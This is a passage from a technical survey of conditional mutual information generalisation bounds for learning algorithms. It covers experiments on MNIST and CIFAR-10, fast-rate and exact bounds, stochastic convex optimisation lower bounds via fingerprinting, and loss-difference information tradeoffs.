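Harutyunyan and colleagues chose settings in which a network generalises well despite having far more parameters than training examples. In the first, they trained a convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters to distinguish the handwritten digits 4 and 9 from the MNIST data set. They used 75, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 examples and trained for 200 passes, with a fixed random seed to make training deterministic. The f-CMI bound was below 1 even with 75 examples and followed the measured generalisation gap as the number of examples grew. Making every layer four times as wide, which raised the number of parameters to about 3 million, left the results almost unchanged. With 4,000 examples, the wider network's gap was about 1%. Using random seeds instead of a fixed one also made little difference.

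In the second setting, Harutyunyan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and trained it further on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 of the photographs. The bound was about three times the gap at all three sizes. At n = 20,000, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. Some excess is unavoidable with a square-root bound. If the network had failed only on unusual examples, as in the calculation above, a gap of 5% would have given a bound of 11.5%.

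They also trained with added noise, using a version of the Langevin algorithm, to compare the f-CMI bound with the bound of Negrea and colleagues, which depends on the gradients during training. After one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the gap was about 2%, the f-CMI bound about 10% and the gradient-based bound about 45%. On MNIST, the gradient-based bound kept rising during training, while the f-CMI bound stayed close to the gap once test accuracy had levelled off, after 16 passes.

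Early in the MNIST training the order was reversed, and the gradient-based bound was smaller until the twelfth pass. The f-CMI bound was large during this period although there was almost no generalisation gap. Hellström and Durisi found the same pattern and suggest that the estimates may be too high when the true information is low. This fits the calculation for predictions that vary freely, since an untrained network's predictions are likely to change from run to run for reasons unrelated to any single coin. Hellström and Durisi also mention that the gradient-based bound averages over the learner's random numbers outside the square root, which may make it smaller at this stage.

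As a harder test, Hellström and Durisi repeated the MNIST experiment with none, half or all of the labels randomised. The networks reached a training error at or near zero in all three cases. The bounds still gave a rough estimate of the test error each time, whereas earlier published bounds for random labels had been vacuous. With completely random labels and no training errors, each pair's loss difference carries 0.35 nats of information, so the square-root bound without the supersample is 0.83, while the true gap is 0.5.

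Hellström and Durisi also varied the network's width, depth and learning rate. With 75 training examples, these choices changed the test error noticeably, and the bounds correctly identified the settings with the lowest and highest error. With 4,000 examples, the test error varied little between settings.

Wang and Mao compared the bounds on artificial data, where they could draw as many supersamples as they liked. They trained a linear classifier on points from two or ten Gaussian clusters in five dimensions, using 50 supersamples and 100 selections for each, a total of 5,000 runs per setting. The bounds that kept the supersample and averaged outside the square root were tighter when the classes were separable and the training error was zero, but bounds that left out the supersample were tighter when the classes overlapped and the training error was high. The f-CMI bound was looser with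 ten overlapping classes than with two, as expected if the predictions contain more information that does not affect the loss. With ten overlapping classes, the loss-difference bound without the supersample was the only one in their main comparison that stayed below 1 at every sample size.

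## Learners with low training error: faster and exact bounds

The square-root bound does not depend on the training loss. With n = 10,000 and a CMI of 50 nats, it allows a gap of 0.1 whether the learner makes hundreds of training errors or none. This is far too loose for a learner that makes none. A gap of 0.1 would then mean about 1,000 errors on ghost examples and none on training examples. If the coins were independent of the model, each error would be equally likely to fall on a training example or a ghost example, so the probability that all 1,000 fell on ghost examples would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For this to happen in every run, the model would have to contain about 1,000 log 2 ≈ 693 nats of information about the coins. A CMI of 50 nats allows only about 72 errors, which is a population loss of 0.0072.

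The square-root proof doesn't account for this because it allows for a loss difference of 1 in every pair. In that case, redrawing the coins could make the difference between the average losses vary by about 1/√n = 0.01. With only 72 errors among the 20,000 examples, it would vary by about 0.0008. Bounds that use this smaller variation can have a fast rate, meaning they shrink like information/n instead of its square root.

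### Twice the training loss

For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

expected population loss ≤ 2 · (expected training loss) + 3·CMI/n.

The proof follows the square-root proof but subtracts u times the training loss from the ghost loss, with u above 1. Take a pair with losses a and b, and let λ = t/n. Under redrawn coins, the pair contributes λ(a − ub) or λ(b − ua) to the exponent with equal probability. The mean of these is negative, which leaves room for the second-order term that produced the square root. Using exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + cx² for x ≤ λ, with c = (e^λ − 1 − λ)/λ², and a² ≤ a, the pair's exponential moment is at most

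1 + ½(a + b) · [ λ(1 − u) + (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + u²) ].

At u = 2 and λ = 1/3, the bracket is about −0.02, so no pair's moment exceeds 1. The Donsker-Varadhan bound then reduces to CMI/t = 3·CMI/n.

With n = 10,000, a CMI of 50 nats and no training loss, the new bound on the population loss is 0.015, and the square-root bound is 0.1. If the training loss is 3% instead, the bounds are 0.075 and 0.13, respectively. The square-root bound is smaller once the training loss exceeds 8.5%.

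Because the bound doubles the training loss, it cannot fall below 6% when the training loss is 3%, however much data is used. Any multiplier u above 1 can replace the 2 if λ is small enough, and the best choice at 3% lowers the bound from 0.075 to 0.062. When CMI/n is much smaller than the training loss L̂, the best choice gives roughly L̂ + 2√(L̂·CMI/n), so the bound again depends on the square root of CMI/n, now multiplied by a factor that depends on the training loss.

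### No training errors

If the training loss is exactly zero, u can grow without limit. A pair with ghost loss b then has an exponential moment of ½·exp(λb) when b is positive, which is at most 1 for λ = log 2. This gives

expected population loss ≤ CMI / (n log 2),

or 0.0072 in the running example, in agreement with the count of 72 errors. The constant cannot be improved, because a learner that stores its whole training set has a CMI of n log 2 and can have a population loss of 1.

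For 0–1 loss, Wang and Mao turn this inequality into an equality by using the loss difference and hiding the supersample from the observer. If the model is wrong on the ghost example, the difference is 1 or −1, and its sign reveals the coin. If the model is right on the ghost example, the difference is 0. Both values of the coin produce a 0 equally often, so the observer learns nothing. Each pair therefore carries log 2 nats with a probability equal to the error rate on new examples, and

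expected population loss = (1/n) Σ I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ) / log 2.

Wang and Mao compare each pair to a communication channel that either delivers the coin's value intact or delivers nothing.

The earlier model is right on all ordinary examples and gets the unusual 1% right only if it trained on them. Each loss difference carries 0.0069 nats of information, and dividing by log 2 gives the generalisation gap exactly, 0.01, whereas the square-root bound gave 0.12. Conditioning on the supersample about doubles the information, so the formula would then give 0.02.

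The identity does not make the population loss easier to measure, because estimating the information from training runs requires counting how often the loss difference is nonzero, and that frequency is the test error. The identity is useful in theory because it lets us convert an upper bound on this information into an upper bound on the error without loosening it.

### Bounds that tolerate a few errors

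The bounds for zero training loss do not apply if even one run in a thousand makes a training error. In *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, Hellström and Durisi trained networks to distinguish the digits 4 and 9. With 75, 250 and 1,000 examples, the networks fitted the training data perfectly, and the zero-loss bound was the tightest available. With 4,000 examples, some networks made training errors, so the bound no longer applied.

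Their alternative compares the training loss L̂ with the midpoint between L̂ and the population loss L. Redrawn coins give each example of a pair an equal chance of counting as training data, so the midpoint is what the training loss would average if the model did not depend on the coins. Write d(q‖p) for the KL divergence between coins with heads probabilities q and p, and B for the average information that a pair of losses carries about its coin. Then

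d( L̂ ‖ (L̂ + L)/2 ) ≤ B,

and the bound on L is the largest value that satisfies this. At zero training loss, it is 2 − 2e^(−B). The proof works with a family of simpler functions whose maximum is d, and chooses among them only after taking averages. Choosing earlier would add at least log(√n)/n to the right-hand side. The bound assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1.

The same losses also give multiclass guarantees. The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two classes. It is the size of the largest set of points that have two candidate labels each, such that the class of models can produce every combination of these choices. For N classes and Natarajan dimension d, Hellström and Durisi show that e-CMI is at most

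d · log( N(N − 1)en/d ).

With ten classes, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 124 nats. The square-root bound on the gap, which has the standard rate up to a logarithmic factor, is then 0.16. If the learner makes no training errors, the bound on its population loss is 0.018.

Wang and Mao tried to reduce the pair of losses to a single number here too. The loss difference no longer works: it is 0 when both losses are 0 and when both are 1, but the ghost loss minus u times the training loss is 0 in one case and 1 − u in the other. They use the loss on the first example of each pair instead, which is a training loss or a ghost loss depending on the coin. Multiply it by 2 if the example is a ghost and by −2u if the learner trained on it. The average is L − uL̂. A fair random sign is called a Rademacher variable, and the unequal weights make this a "shifted" one. If a single loss carries S nats about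 its coin on average, the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

L ≤ uL̂ + S/C whenever e^(2C) + e^(−2uC) ≤ 2.

This again requires only losses between 0 and 1.

The table applies these bounds to two hypothetical classifiers, with the supersample hidden. Each entry is an upper bound on the population error, in percent. The first classifier makes no training errors and is wrong on 1% of new examples. The second is wrong on 3% of its training examples and 5% of new ones. If the two losses in a pair are independent given the coin, the pair provides 0.0069 nats of information about the coin for the first classifier and 0.0026 for the second. A single loss provides about half as much.

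| Bound | No training errors, true error 1% | 3% training errors, true error 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| Twice the training loss plus 3B | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Pair of losses, best u and λ | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Binary KL divergence | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Zero training loss only | 1.0 | does not apply |
| Single loss, best u and C | 1.0 | 5.0 |

No ranking of these bounds holds in every case. At zero training loss, the square-root bound is tighter than the linear bound in the third row once a pair carries more than 0.27 nats of information. At high training loss, it can also be tighter than the binary KL bound. In Wang and Mao's experiment with ten overlapping classes, the binary KL bound was vacuous at every sample size.

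Wang and Mao also replace the extra multiple of the training loss with a measure of how much the training losses vary. Their variance measures how they differ between examples within a run, and their sharpness measures how the loss on one example differs between runs. Both bounds assume 0–1 loss. For an average training loss L̂(W) in a single run, the variance is

V(γ) = E[L̂(W)] − (1 − γ²)·E[L̂(W)²], with γ between 0 and 1.

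Zero variance and zero training error are equivalent conditions, although Wang and Mao describe the first as weaker. This is because L̂(W)² never exceeds L̂(W), so V(γ) is at least γ² times the expected training error. Zero sharpness is also equivalent to zero training error. In their experiments with handwritten digits and colour photographs, the sharpness bound was still clearly tighter than the binary KL bound.

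### Noisy labels

If some labels are wrong, even the best model has errors, and a bound that multiplies the training loss stays well above the true loss. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, measure every model against the best one in the class, f*. They assume a Bernstein condition: for every model f in the class,

E[ (ℓ(f, Z) − ℓ(f*, Z))² ] ≤ K · ( E[ ℓ(f, Z) − ℓ(f*, Z) ] )^β,

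for some constant K and some β between 0 and 1. In words, a model that is nearly as good as f* must also have nearly the same losses.

Suppose f* is the true rule and someone has flipped 10% of the labels at random. If a model disagrees with f* on a fraction p of inputs, its loss differs from that of f* on exactly those inputs, so the left-hand side is p. The model is wrong on 90% of them and f* is wrong on the other 10%, so the model's expected loss is higher by 0.8p. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and K = 1.25.

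For losses between 0 and 1, Grünwald and colleagues bound the expected gap by a term of order (CMI/n)^(1/(2−β)), plus at most the amount by which the learner's training loss exceeds that of f*. An empirical risk minimiser never has a higher training loss than f*, so the second term drops out. The exponent is ½ at β = 0, where the Bernstein condition always holds, and 1 at β = 1. The proof uses the squared difference from f* only on the ghost example. The model has not trained on that example, so the Bernstein condition can replace the square with the expected difference.

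The theorem's constants are large. With the flipped labels, n = 10,000 and a CMI of 50 nats, it gives a bound of 0.38, compared with 0.1 from the square-root bound. The theorem's bound is tighter only above about 140,000 examples.

The paper also proves PAC-Bayesian versions. Their reference distribution may depend on the supersample, which lets them cover every class of finite VC dimension. They contain an extra term of order 1/√n, which does not grow with the complexity of the class. No bound on the gap for a single data set can avoid this term, because the training loss varies by chance even for a fixed model. If the model has a 10% error rate, its training loss on 10,000 examples typically differs from the population loss by 0.003.

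### Optimal rates when a perfect classifier exists

If some model in a class of VC dimension d makes no errors, the best possible learner has an expected error of order d/n. Whether CMI can be used to prove this rate depends on the learner. For support vector machines with nine input variables, Haghifam and colleagues proved in 2021 that CMI is at most 13.9 nats. This gives an expected error of at most 20/n, a rate that is optimal up to a constant factor. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.002, compared with 0.053 for the square-root bound from the same 13.9 nats.

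For some classes, no proper learner reaches this rate, which is a limit on proper learning and not on CMI. For classes with a finite star number s, the same paper constructs an empirical risk minimiser with a CMI of order d log(s/d), which does not grow with n.

Improper learners include the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. To predict the label of a new point, it lists every way the class can label the n training points and the new point. It links any two labellings that differ at a single point, and directs each link so that at most d links lead away from any labelling. If two labellings fit the training data, the algorithm chooses the one their link points to. If we treat each of the n + 1 points as the new one in turn, the algorithm errs only where a link leads away from the true labelling, which happens at most d times. The expected error is therefore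 at most d/(n + 1).

Haghifam and colleagues show that the e-CMI of this algorithm is at most d log((n + 1)/d) + 2d log 2. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 83 nats, which gives an error of at most 0.012, about twelve times the direct guarantee of 0.001. They remove the logarithmic factor only for a randomised version of the algorithm on one simple class, in which each rule labels a single point positive.

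They also prove a more general result. For any learner with no training errors, e-CMI/n tends to zero exactly when the expected error R does, because

(2/3)·R ≤ e-CMI/n ≤ h(R) + R log 2,

where h(R) is the entropy of a coin with heads probability R. The upper limit is of order R log(1/R), so a logarithm may be lost here too. The paper left open whether e-CMI/n and R always shrink at the same rate. Two other questions it left open were whether a randomised one-inclusion graph achieves an e-CMI of order d for every class, and whether every empirical risk minimiser has bounded e-CMI when the star number is finite.

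Leave-one-out sampling avoids the logarithm. If a learner makes no training errors, it can be wrong on only one of the n + 1 examples, the one held out. When it is wrong, that example can be identified from the losses, which therefore contain log(n + 1) nats of information. The expected error is thus at most the leave-one-out information divided by log(n + 1). For the one-inclusion graph with d = 10 and n = 10,000, the losses contain at most 0.0102 nats and the bound is 0.0011. Haghifam, Moran and colleagues used this connection in their 2022 paper on leave-one-out CMI to recover the optimal d/n rate.

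### The binary Jensen-Shannon bound

The single-loss bounds above are close to the true error but not equal to it when there are training errors. Dong and colleagues close the remaining gap with the binary Jensen-Shannon divergence d_JS(p‖q), which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between coins with heads probabilities p and q. With m = (p + q)/2, it equals

h(m) − ½h(p) − ½h(q).

*Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses twice this quantity for a similar purpose.

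For a 0–1 loss, a single loss is a coin flip with heads probability L̂ if the learner trained on the example and L if it did not. The information it carries about the selection bit is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two flips, so

d_JS(L̂‖L) = S.

Dong and colleagues thus reverse the earlier calculation for guessing one coin. A training error of 5% and information of 0.042 nats together imply a population error of 25%.

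This requires two assumptions. The learner must not depend on the order of its examples, so that all pairs have the same distribution. The training loss must also be no higher than the population loss, because the equation can have a second solution below the training loss. For the classifier with 3% training errors, S is 0.0013 nats, which is consistent with a population error of either 5% or about 1.5%, and the second assumption rules out the 1.5%.

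To cover any loss between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues round each loss to 0 or 1 at random, so that a loss of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3. This leaves the average training and test losses unchanged and cannot increase the information. The equality holds for the rounded losses. They extend it to unbounded losses by adding up the results for a series of thresholds, but this requires the training loss to be lower than the test loss at every threshold.

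"Exactly tight" therefore means that the training loss and the information together determine the population loss. Computing the information directly requires the joint distribution of the rounded loss and the coin, which has only two unknowns, the training loss and the population loss, because the coin is fair. An experimenter who estimates this distribution from ghost examples has already measured the test error, and the formula returns the same number. The bound must therefore match the measured error, apart from sampling and rounding noise, as it does on every task in the paper's experiments.

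We can learn something new from the formula only when a limit on the information comes from another source, such as an analysis of the algorithm, and the bound is then no longer exact. With a CMI of 50 nats, n = 10,000 and no training loss, S is at most 0.005 nats. The binary Jensen-Shannon bound is then 0.014, twice the 0.0072 given by the bound for zero training loss. At a training loss of 3%, the binary Jensen-Shannon bound is 0.074, while the best linear bound is 0.062. The binary Jensen-Shannon bound is looser because CMI/n limits the information in a pair of losses, and a single loss usually carries only about half of that.

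## Problems where the bounds stay large although the model generalises

With a 0–1 loss and no training errors, the information in the loss differences is proportional to the population loss, so both shrink together. With a continuous loss, however, a tiny difference between two losses can reveal a coin as clearly as a large one, so the information can stay near its maximum while the generalisation gap goes to zero.

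### The mean of Gaussian data

The earlier learner, which returns the mean of n Gaussian measurements with variance σ² and is scored by squared error, has a gap of 2σ²/n. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2020) compared several bounds for this learner in *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error*. The table gives their results for σ = 1.

| Information measured | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
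|---|---|---|
| About the whole training set | infinite | infinite |
| About each training example | 0.143 | 0.0141 |
| About the coins, given the whole supersample | at least 0.26 | at least 0.26 |
| About each coin, given only its own pair | 0.113 | 0.0113 |
| True gap | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The CMI bound does not shrink at all, because the mean and the supersample together reveal every coin for any n. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to how much the observer sees, and showed the observer only the pair in question. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

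|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( 2·I(W; Uᵢ | pair i) ).

This information is never larger than the information given the whole supersample. For the Gaussian mean it is far smaller, because the other n − 1 examples are now unknown and act as noise. If the pair contains a and b, the sample mean is normally distributed around a/n or b/n (taking the true mean as 0), with a standard deviation of about σ/√n. The two centres are much closer together than one standard deviation, so the information is only about (a − b)²/(8σ²(n − 1)) nats, or 0.0025 on average for n = 100.

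This restores the 1/√n rate, although the true gap shrinks like 1/n. It also depends on the data having few dimensions. With d independent coordinates, the pair's information is about d/(4(n − 1)) nats when this value is small, and approaches log 2 when d is much larger than n. For n = 100 and d = 6,400, the two possible centres are typically 11 standard deviations apart, so the pair alone is enough to identify the training example.

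### Stochastic convex optimisation

Researchers study the high-dimensional case through stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a parameter vector w from a convex set in d dimensions. The loss f(w, z) is convex in w for every example z. The learner sees n examples and tries to minimise the population loss, and the excess risk is the difference between the population loss it achieves and the minimum. In the standard version, w has length at most R, and moving w changes the loss by at most L times the distance moved. We can take L = R = 1 without loss of generality.

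With suitable settings, gradient descent on n training examples has an excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension d, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Some other algorithms that minimise the training loss overfit unless n grows with d. A bound that depends only on the class of models is the same for gradient descent and these algorithms, so this problem is a natural test for bounds that depend on the algorithm.

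*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) adapts the CMI bound to this setting, where it becomes √(8·CMI/n). At the maximum CMI the bound is 2.35, although the loss on a given example can vary by at most 2. The paper then constructs problems on which gradient descent generalises but the bound stays at this level.

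### Gradient descent that marks its training examples

The simpler construction has d = 2n² coordinates. Each example z is a vector with a 1 in one random coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩, the negative of the weight on the example's coordinate. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes n² steps of size 1/(n√n).

The gradient of the training loss is always minus the average of the training examples, so every step adds a multiple of that average to w. If the training examples all have different coordinates, w ends with a weight of 1/√n on each coordinate in the training set and 0 on the others. For n = 100, there are 20,000 coordinates, the training loss is −0.1, the population loss is −0.0005, and the gap is just under 0.1.

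The loss on a ghost example is 0 unless some training example has the same coordinate, which has probability at most 1/(2n), or 0.5%. In all other pairs, the training example is the one with the nonzero loss. The e-CMI is therefore at least n log 2 − 0.35 nats, almost its maximum, and the bound is about 2.35 for every n. Haghifam and colleagues prove the weaker statement that e-CMI is at least a tenth of the maximum, which is enough to stop the bound from vanishing. Measuring one coin at a time or hiding the supersample does not help, because the sign of the loss difference reveals the coin.

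Much simpler arguments bound the gap here. Replacing one training example moves w by at most √(2/n), so no loss changes by more than 0.14, and uniform stability bounds the gap by the same number. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that uniform stability can predict generalisation where bounds based on relative entropy cannot. With a linear loss, we can also bound the gap without knowing the algorithm, because the gap is the inner product of w with the difference between the training average and the true mean. That difference has an expected length of at most 1/√n, so the expected gap is at most 0.1 for any learner whose w has length at most 1, even one that memorises its data.

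In a second construction, Haghifam and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise to w in the analysis cannot hide the training examples without substantially changing the loss. The construction has d ≈ 1.5n²·2ⁿ dimensions. Each coordinate of an example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about 1.5n² coordinates are 0 in every training example. The loss contains a penalty that holds a weight near zero if any training example has a 1 in that coordinate. Gradient descent moves the unpenalised weights slightly further from zero, which reveals the all-zero coordinates. A ghost example almost certainly has a 1 in at least one of them, which distinguishes it from the training examples. Noise with variance s² in each coordinate adds about s²d to the squared length of w, and the loss depends on that length. Noise weak enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged is therefore far too weak to hide the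 all-zero coordinates. For n = 100, however, the construction needs about 10³⁴ dimensions.

### Accuracy forces the model to reveal its data

Both constructions concern gradient descent, but several papers prove that no algorithm can reach the same accuracy while revealing less about its training data. The proofs use "fingerprinting" lemmas, which researchers in differential privacy developed to show that accurate statistics reveal who is in a data set.

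Consider one coordinate of the data, which is 1 or −1 with mean p, and let a(p) be the learner's average output in that coordinate. Differentiating the probability of the training set with respect to p gives

(1 − p²)·a′(p) = E[ output · Σ (zᵢ − p) ].

Now draw p at random with a density proportional to (1 − p²)^(κ/2 − 1). Integrating by parts gives

E[ output · Σ (zᵢ − p) ] = κ · E[ output · p ].

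The right-hand side measures how well the output tracks the unknown mean, and the left-hand side measures how well it tracks the training examples' accidental deviations from that mean. An accurate learner must track the mean, so its output must also track these deviations.

To see how many examples this affects, take the loss −⟨w, z⟩ with w in the unit ball, and examples whose d coordinates are each 1/√d or −1/√d. Let μ be their mean. The best possible loss is −‖μ‖, so a learner with excess risk ε has ⟨w, μ⟩ ≥ ‖μ‖ − ε. With κ ≈ 1/(4ε²), ‖μ‖ is about 2ε, and by the identity, the sum of ⟨w, zᵢ − μ⟩ over the training set is at least 1/(4ε) on average. In dimension 32n or more, the squares of these terms add up to at most about 2, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it takes at least about 1/(32ε²) examples to produce a sum this large. On a fresh example, the corresponding term is typically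 no larger than 1/√d, so in high dimension the training examples stand out.

Livni's *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) applies this kind of argument to the unconditional mutual information, with the loss ‖w − z‖². Any learner with expected excess risk ε has some distribution on which I(W; Z) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), ignoring logarithms. The information therefore grows with the dimension, although the problem gets no harder. The constants in the proof are so large that, at n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees one nat only above about 3 × 10³⁰ dimensions. The actual information can be much larger, since the mean of 100 such examples contains about 3 nats per coordinate when each sign is equally likely. Livni left open whether an optimal learner could have a CMI well below √n.

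Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) showed in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the answer is no. For the linear loss above, every learner that reaches excess risk ε with high probability has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as a parabola, the lower bound is of order 1/ε. The smallest sample sizes that allow an excess risk of ε are of the same orders, so a learner that uses its data efficiently reveals a constant fraction of its coins. The same lower bounds hold for Zhou and colleagues' version, which considers one pair at a time, at least for proper learners.

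A large total could come from a little information about each of many examples, so Attias and colleagues also constructed an attacker that uses the model and the data distribution to decide whether a given example was in the training set. With high probability it does not mistake a fresh example for a training example, and with constant probability it correctly identifies on the order of 1/ε² training examples, up to logarithmic factors. Therefore, no compression scheme of fixed size can learn these problems at the optimal sample size.

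In *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych and colleagues (2025) obtained such an attack in far fewer dimensions. They proved a new fingerprinting lemma for sparse examples, whose coordinates are mostly zero.

| Result | Learner | Loss and examples | Dimension | What some distribution forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | Excess risk ε on average | Squared distance, random signs | Any | I(W; Z) of order d/(ε⁵n⁶) |
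| Attias and colleagues | Excess risk ε with high probability | Linear or strongly convex, random signs | At least order n² log n | CMI of order 1/ε² or 1/ε |
| Voitovych and colleagues | Excess risk of order 1/√n on average | Linear, sparse random signs | At least order n log(1/ξ) | An attacker recognises a constant fraction of the training set and accuses a fresh example with probability at most ξ |

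A learner with plenty of data can avoid a vacuous bound by ignoring most of the data. Attias and colleagues use this to show that their limits are the best possible. If 100 examples are enough for the accuracy we want and we have 10,000, the learner can train on a random 100 and discard the other 99%. Its CMI is then at most 69 nats, and the bound for this setting is 0.24.

### Information in the loss differences

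A lower bound on the information a model reveals does not imply a lower bound on the information its losses reveal, because the data-processing inequality only shows that the losses reveal no more than the model does. This leaves open the possibility that smaller quantities, such as ld-CMI, are small for accurate learners. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proved that they are not, and checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean.

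The theorem covers losses of the form φ(⟨w, z⟩) + g(w), with w in the unit ball. Like the logistic loss, φ is smooth and convex with a nonzero slope at 0. The regulariser g penalises large weights, and its growth and curvature follow the same power r ≥ 2 of the length of w, with r = 2 for ridge regularisation, ½‖w‖². Each example has independent coordinates of ±1/√d, and d is at least 32n. The learner is proper, its expected excess risk is at most ε for every such distribution, and n is of the order of the smallest sample size that allows this. That size is of order 1/ε for ridge regularisation, ε^(−3/2) for r = 4, and 1/ε² without a regulariser.

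The observer sees the n loss differences after someone has added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each. On the worst distribution in the family, the information about the coins is then of order

n / (1 + (τ/ε)²).

Without noise, the information is a constant fraction of the maximum. This holds whether the observer sees one difference at a time or all of them, and with or without the supersample. Noise as large as the excess risk still leaves a constant amount of information per pair.

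Accuracy on a single distribution does not force a learner to reveal its data, because a learner that always returns the best w for that distribution is perfectly accurate and reveals nothing. Yueksel therefore averages over randomly chosen distributions, using the fingerprinting identity above. Some of the other conditions are also necessary. If φ has zero slope at 0, then w = 0 is always optimal, and a learner can return it without looking at the data. The dimension must be at least of order n/log n, because in fewer dimensions a learner could round its output with little loss of accuracy, and the rounded output would have too few possible values to reveal most of the coins.

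The ridge learner shows where the information comes from. With φ(t) = −t, the w that minimises the training loss is the training mean. The excess risk is at most 1/(2n), and if every sign is equally likely the gap is exactly 1/n. Subtracting the losses on the two examples of a pair cancels the regulariser and leaves the inner product of w with the difference between the first example and the second. The training example of the pair makes up 1/n of the mean and has length 1, so it contributes about 1/n to this inner product, with a sign that depends on the coin. The other n − 1 training examples add noise with a standard deviation of √(2/(nd)), since random vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular.

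For n = 100 and d = 6,400, the signal is a loss difference of about 0.01 and the noise is 0.0018, so the sign of the difference reveals the coin almost every time. If we add noise of τ = 0.005, equal to the excess risk, the observer guesses 97% of the coins correctly. At τ = 0.1 the observer guesses 54% correctly, and the information is 0.005 nats per pair, or 0.5 nats over all 100 pairs.

The constants in the theorem are much less precise than this. For ridge regression they are roughly 0.0003 and 4.8 nats per pair, and the upper one is useless without noise because a pair's information cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Yueksel therefore measured the information for ridge and logistic regression, with d = 64n and n from 50 to 3,000, and found between 0.62 and 0.63 nats per pair in every run. The corresponding bounds for ridge regression were at least 2.09 and were between 128 and 6,290 times the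 true gap.

### The range and the typical size of a loss difference

A short inequality explains these numbers. For each value of the loss difference Δᵢ, let s be the probability that the coin was 0 minus the probability that it was 1. The expected gap in the pair is E[s·Δᵢ], which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits to √(E[s²]·E[Δᵢ²]). The information about a fair coin is at least E[s²]/2. Together these give

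|expected gap in pair i| ≤ √( 2·E[Δᵢ²]·I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ) ),

for bounded and unbounded losses alike.

The inequality also implies that the information is at least half the squared ratio of the gap to the typical size of a loss difference. Information is large when membership in the training set accounts for most of the difference between the two losses, and this can happen however small that difference is. The usual bound then multiplies the information by the largest difference the loss allows, which is 2 for the ridge learner, although the typical difference is 0.01. Accurate learners in Yueksel's class have short weight vectors, so their loss differences are of order ε while the range stays of order 1.

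Using the typical size instead of the range lowers the ridge learner's bound from 2.35 to 0.012, close to the gap of 0.01. For the mean of one-dimensional Gaussian data, it lowers the bound to the true gap, 2σ²/n, because with the supersample hidden, Δᵢ contains about 1/(2n²) nats and its mean square is close to 4σ⁴.

In high dimension, however, the information term does little to tighten the bound. The gap can never exceed the root-mean-square loss difference, which alone gives a bound of 0.010 for the ridge learner. Multiplying by √(2I), with I near log 2, makes the bound slightly worse. In Yueksel's ridge experiments, the root-mean-square difference exceeded the gap by only 12 to 13%. In the one-dimensional case, that difference alone would be useless as a bound, because two examples usually have very different losses for reasons unrelated to training. The information term makes the bound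 small in that case.

The scale of the losses also matters when we compare learners. Yueksel compares the training mean with a rescaled copy of it, each optimal for a different regulariser. Each can be computed from the other, so the two models contain exactly the same information. The rescaling multiplies the loss differences by about n^(1/3). Under noise of n^(−2/3), the training mean's loss differences contain at most 2.1·n^(1/3) nats on any distribution in the family, while the rescaled copy's contain at least 0.087·n nats on one of them. With a million examples, that is about 210 nats against 87,000. Results about the model alone therefore can't determine how much an observer with limited precision learns from its losses.

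The tradeoff also limits differential privacy. A learner with privacy parameter p treats a training example almost like a fresh one when p is small. Its expected signed loss difference is at most e^p − 1 times its average absolute difference, plus a small term for the additive slack δ. An accurate learner's signed difference must be at least a constant fraction of that average. If the fraction were one half and δ were 0, p would have to be at least log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. An accurate learner in this class therefore can't have a privacy parameter near zero at the optimal sample size, unless δ is at least of order ε, so the earlier argument from privacy to a small CMI doesn't apply to these problems.

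### Repairs by stability, noise, projection and rounding

Yueksel's theorem does not cover bounds that scale the information by stability, which Wang and Mao proposed in another 2023 paper, or bounds that project and quantise the model, which Sefidgaran and colleagues proposed in 2025. We can try simple versions of both ideas on the ridge learner.

Wang and Mao's measure conditions on models instead of examples. It compares the losses on example i of two models whose training sets differ only in that example, with a coin flip deciding which model comes first. The relevant range is now the largest change that one training example can make to its own loss. For the ridge learner this range is 2/n, or 0.02, so the per-pair formula gives at most 0.024. For gradient descent on the coordinate problem, the formula gives about 0.12, compared with a gap of 0.1. This corrects the rate in both cases,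 but the stability argument alone gives a tighter bound of 0.02 for the ridge learner. The information term improves on the stability bound only when the information is below half a nat per pair. The correction also requires a stable learner.

Another option is to add a lot of noise to the loss differences, but only in the analysis. Noise with mean zero leaves the expected gap unchanged but makes the coins harder to infer. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the ridge learner's information drops to about 0.0000125 nats per pair, and Yueksel's version of the bound is 0.014. This works because the noise is added directly to the loss differences, whereas Haghifam and colleagues' approach failed because they added noise to the weights, which changed the losses themselves. However, Yueksel notes that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound of the same order without using mutual information.

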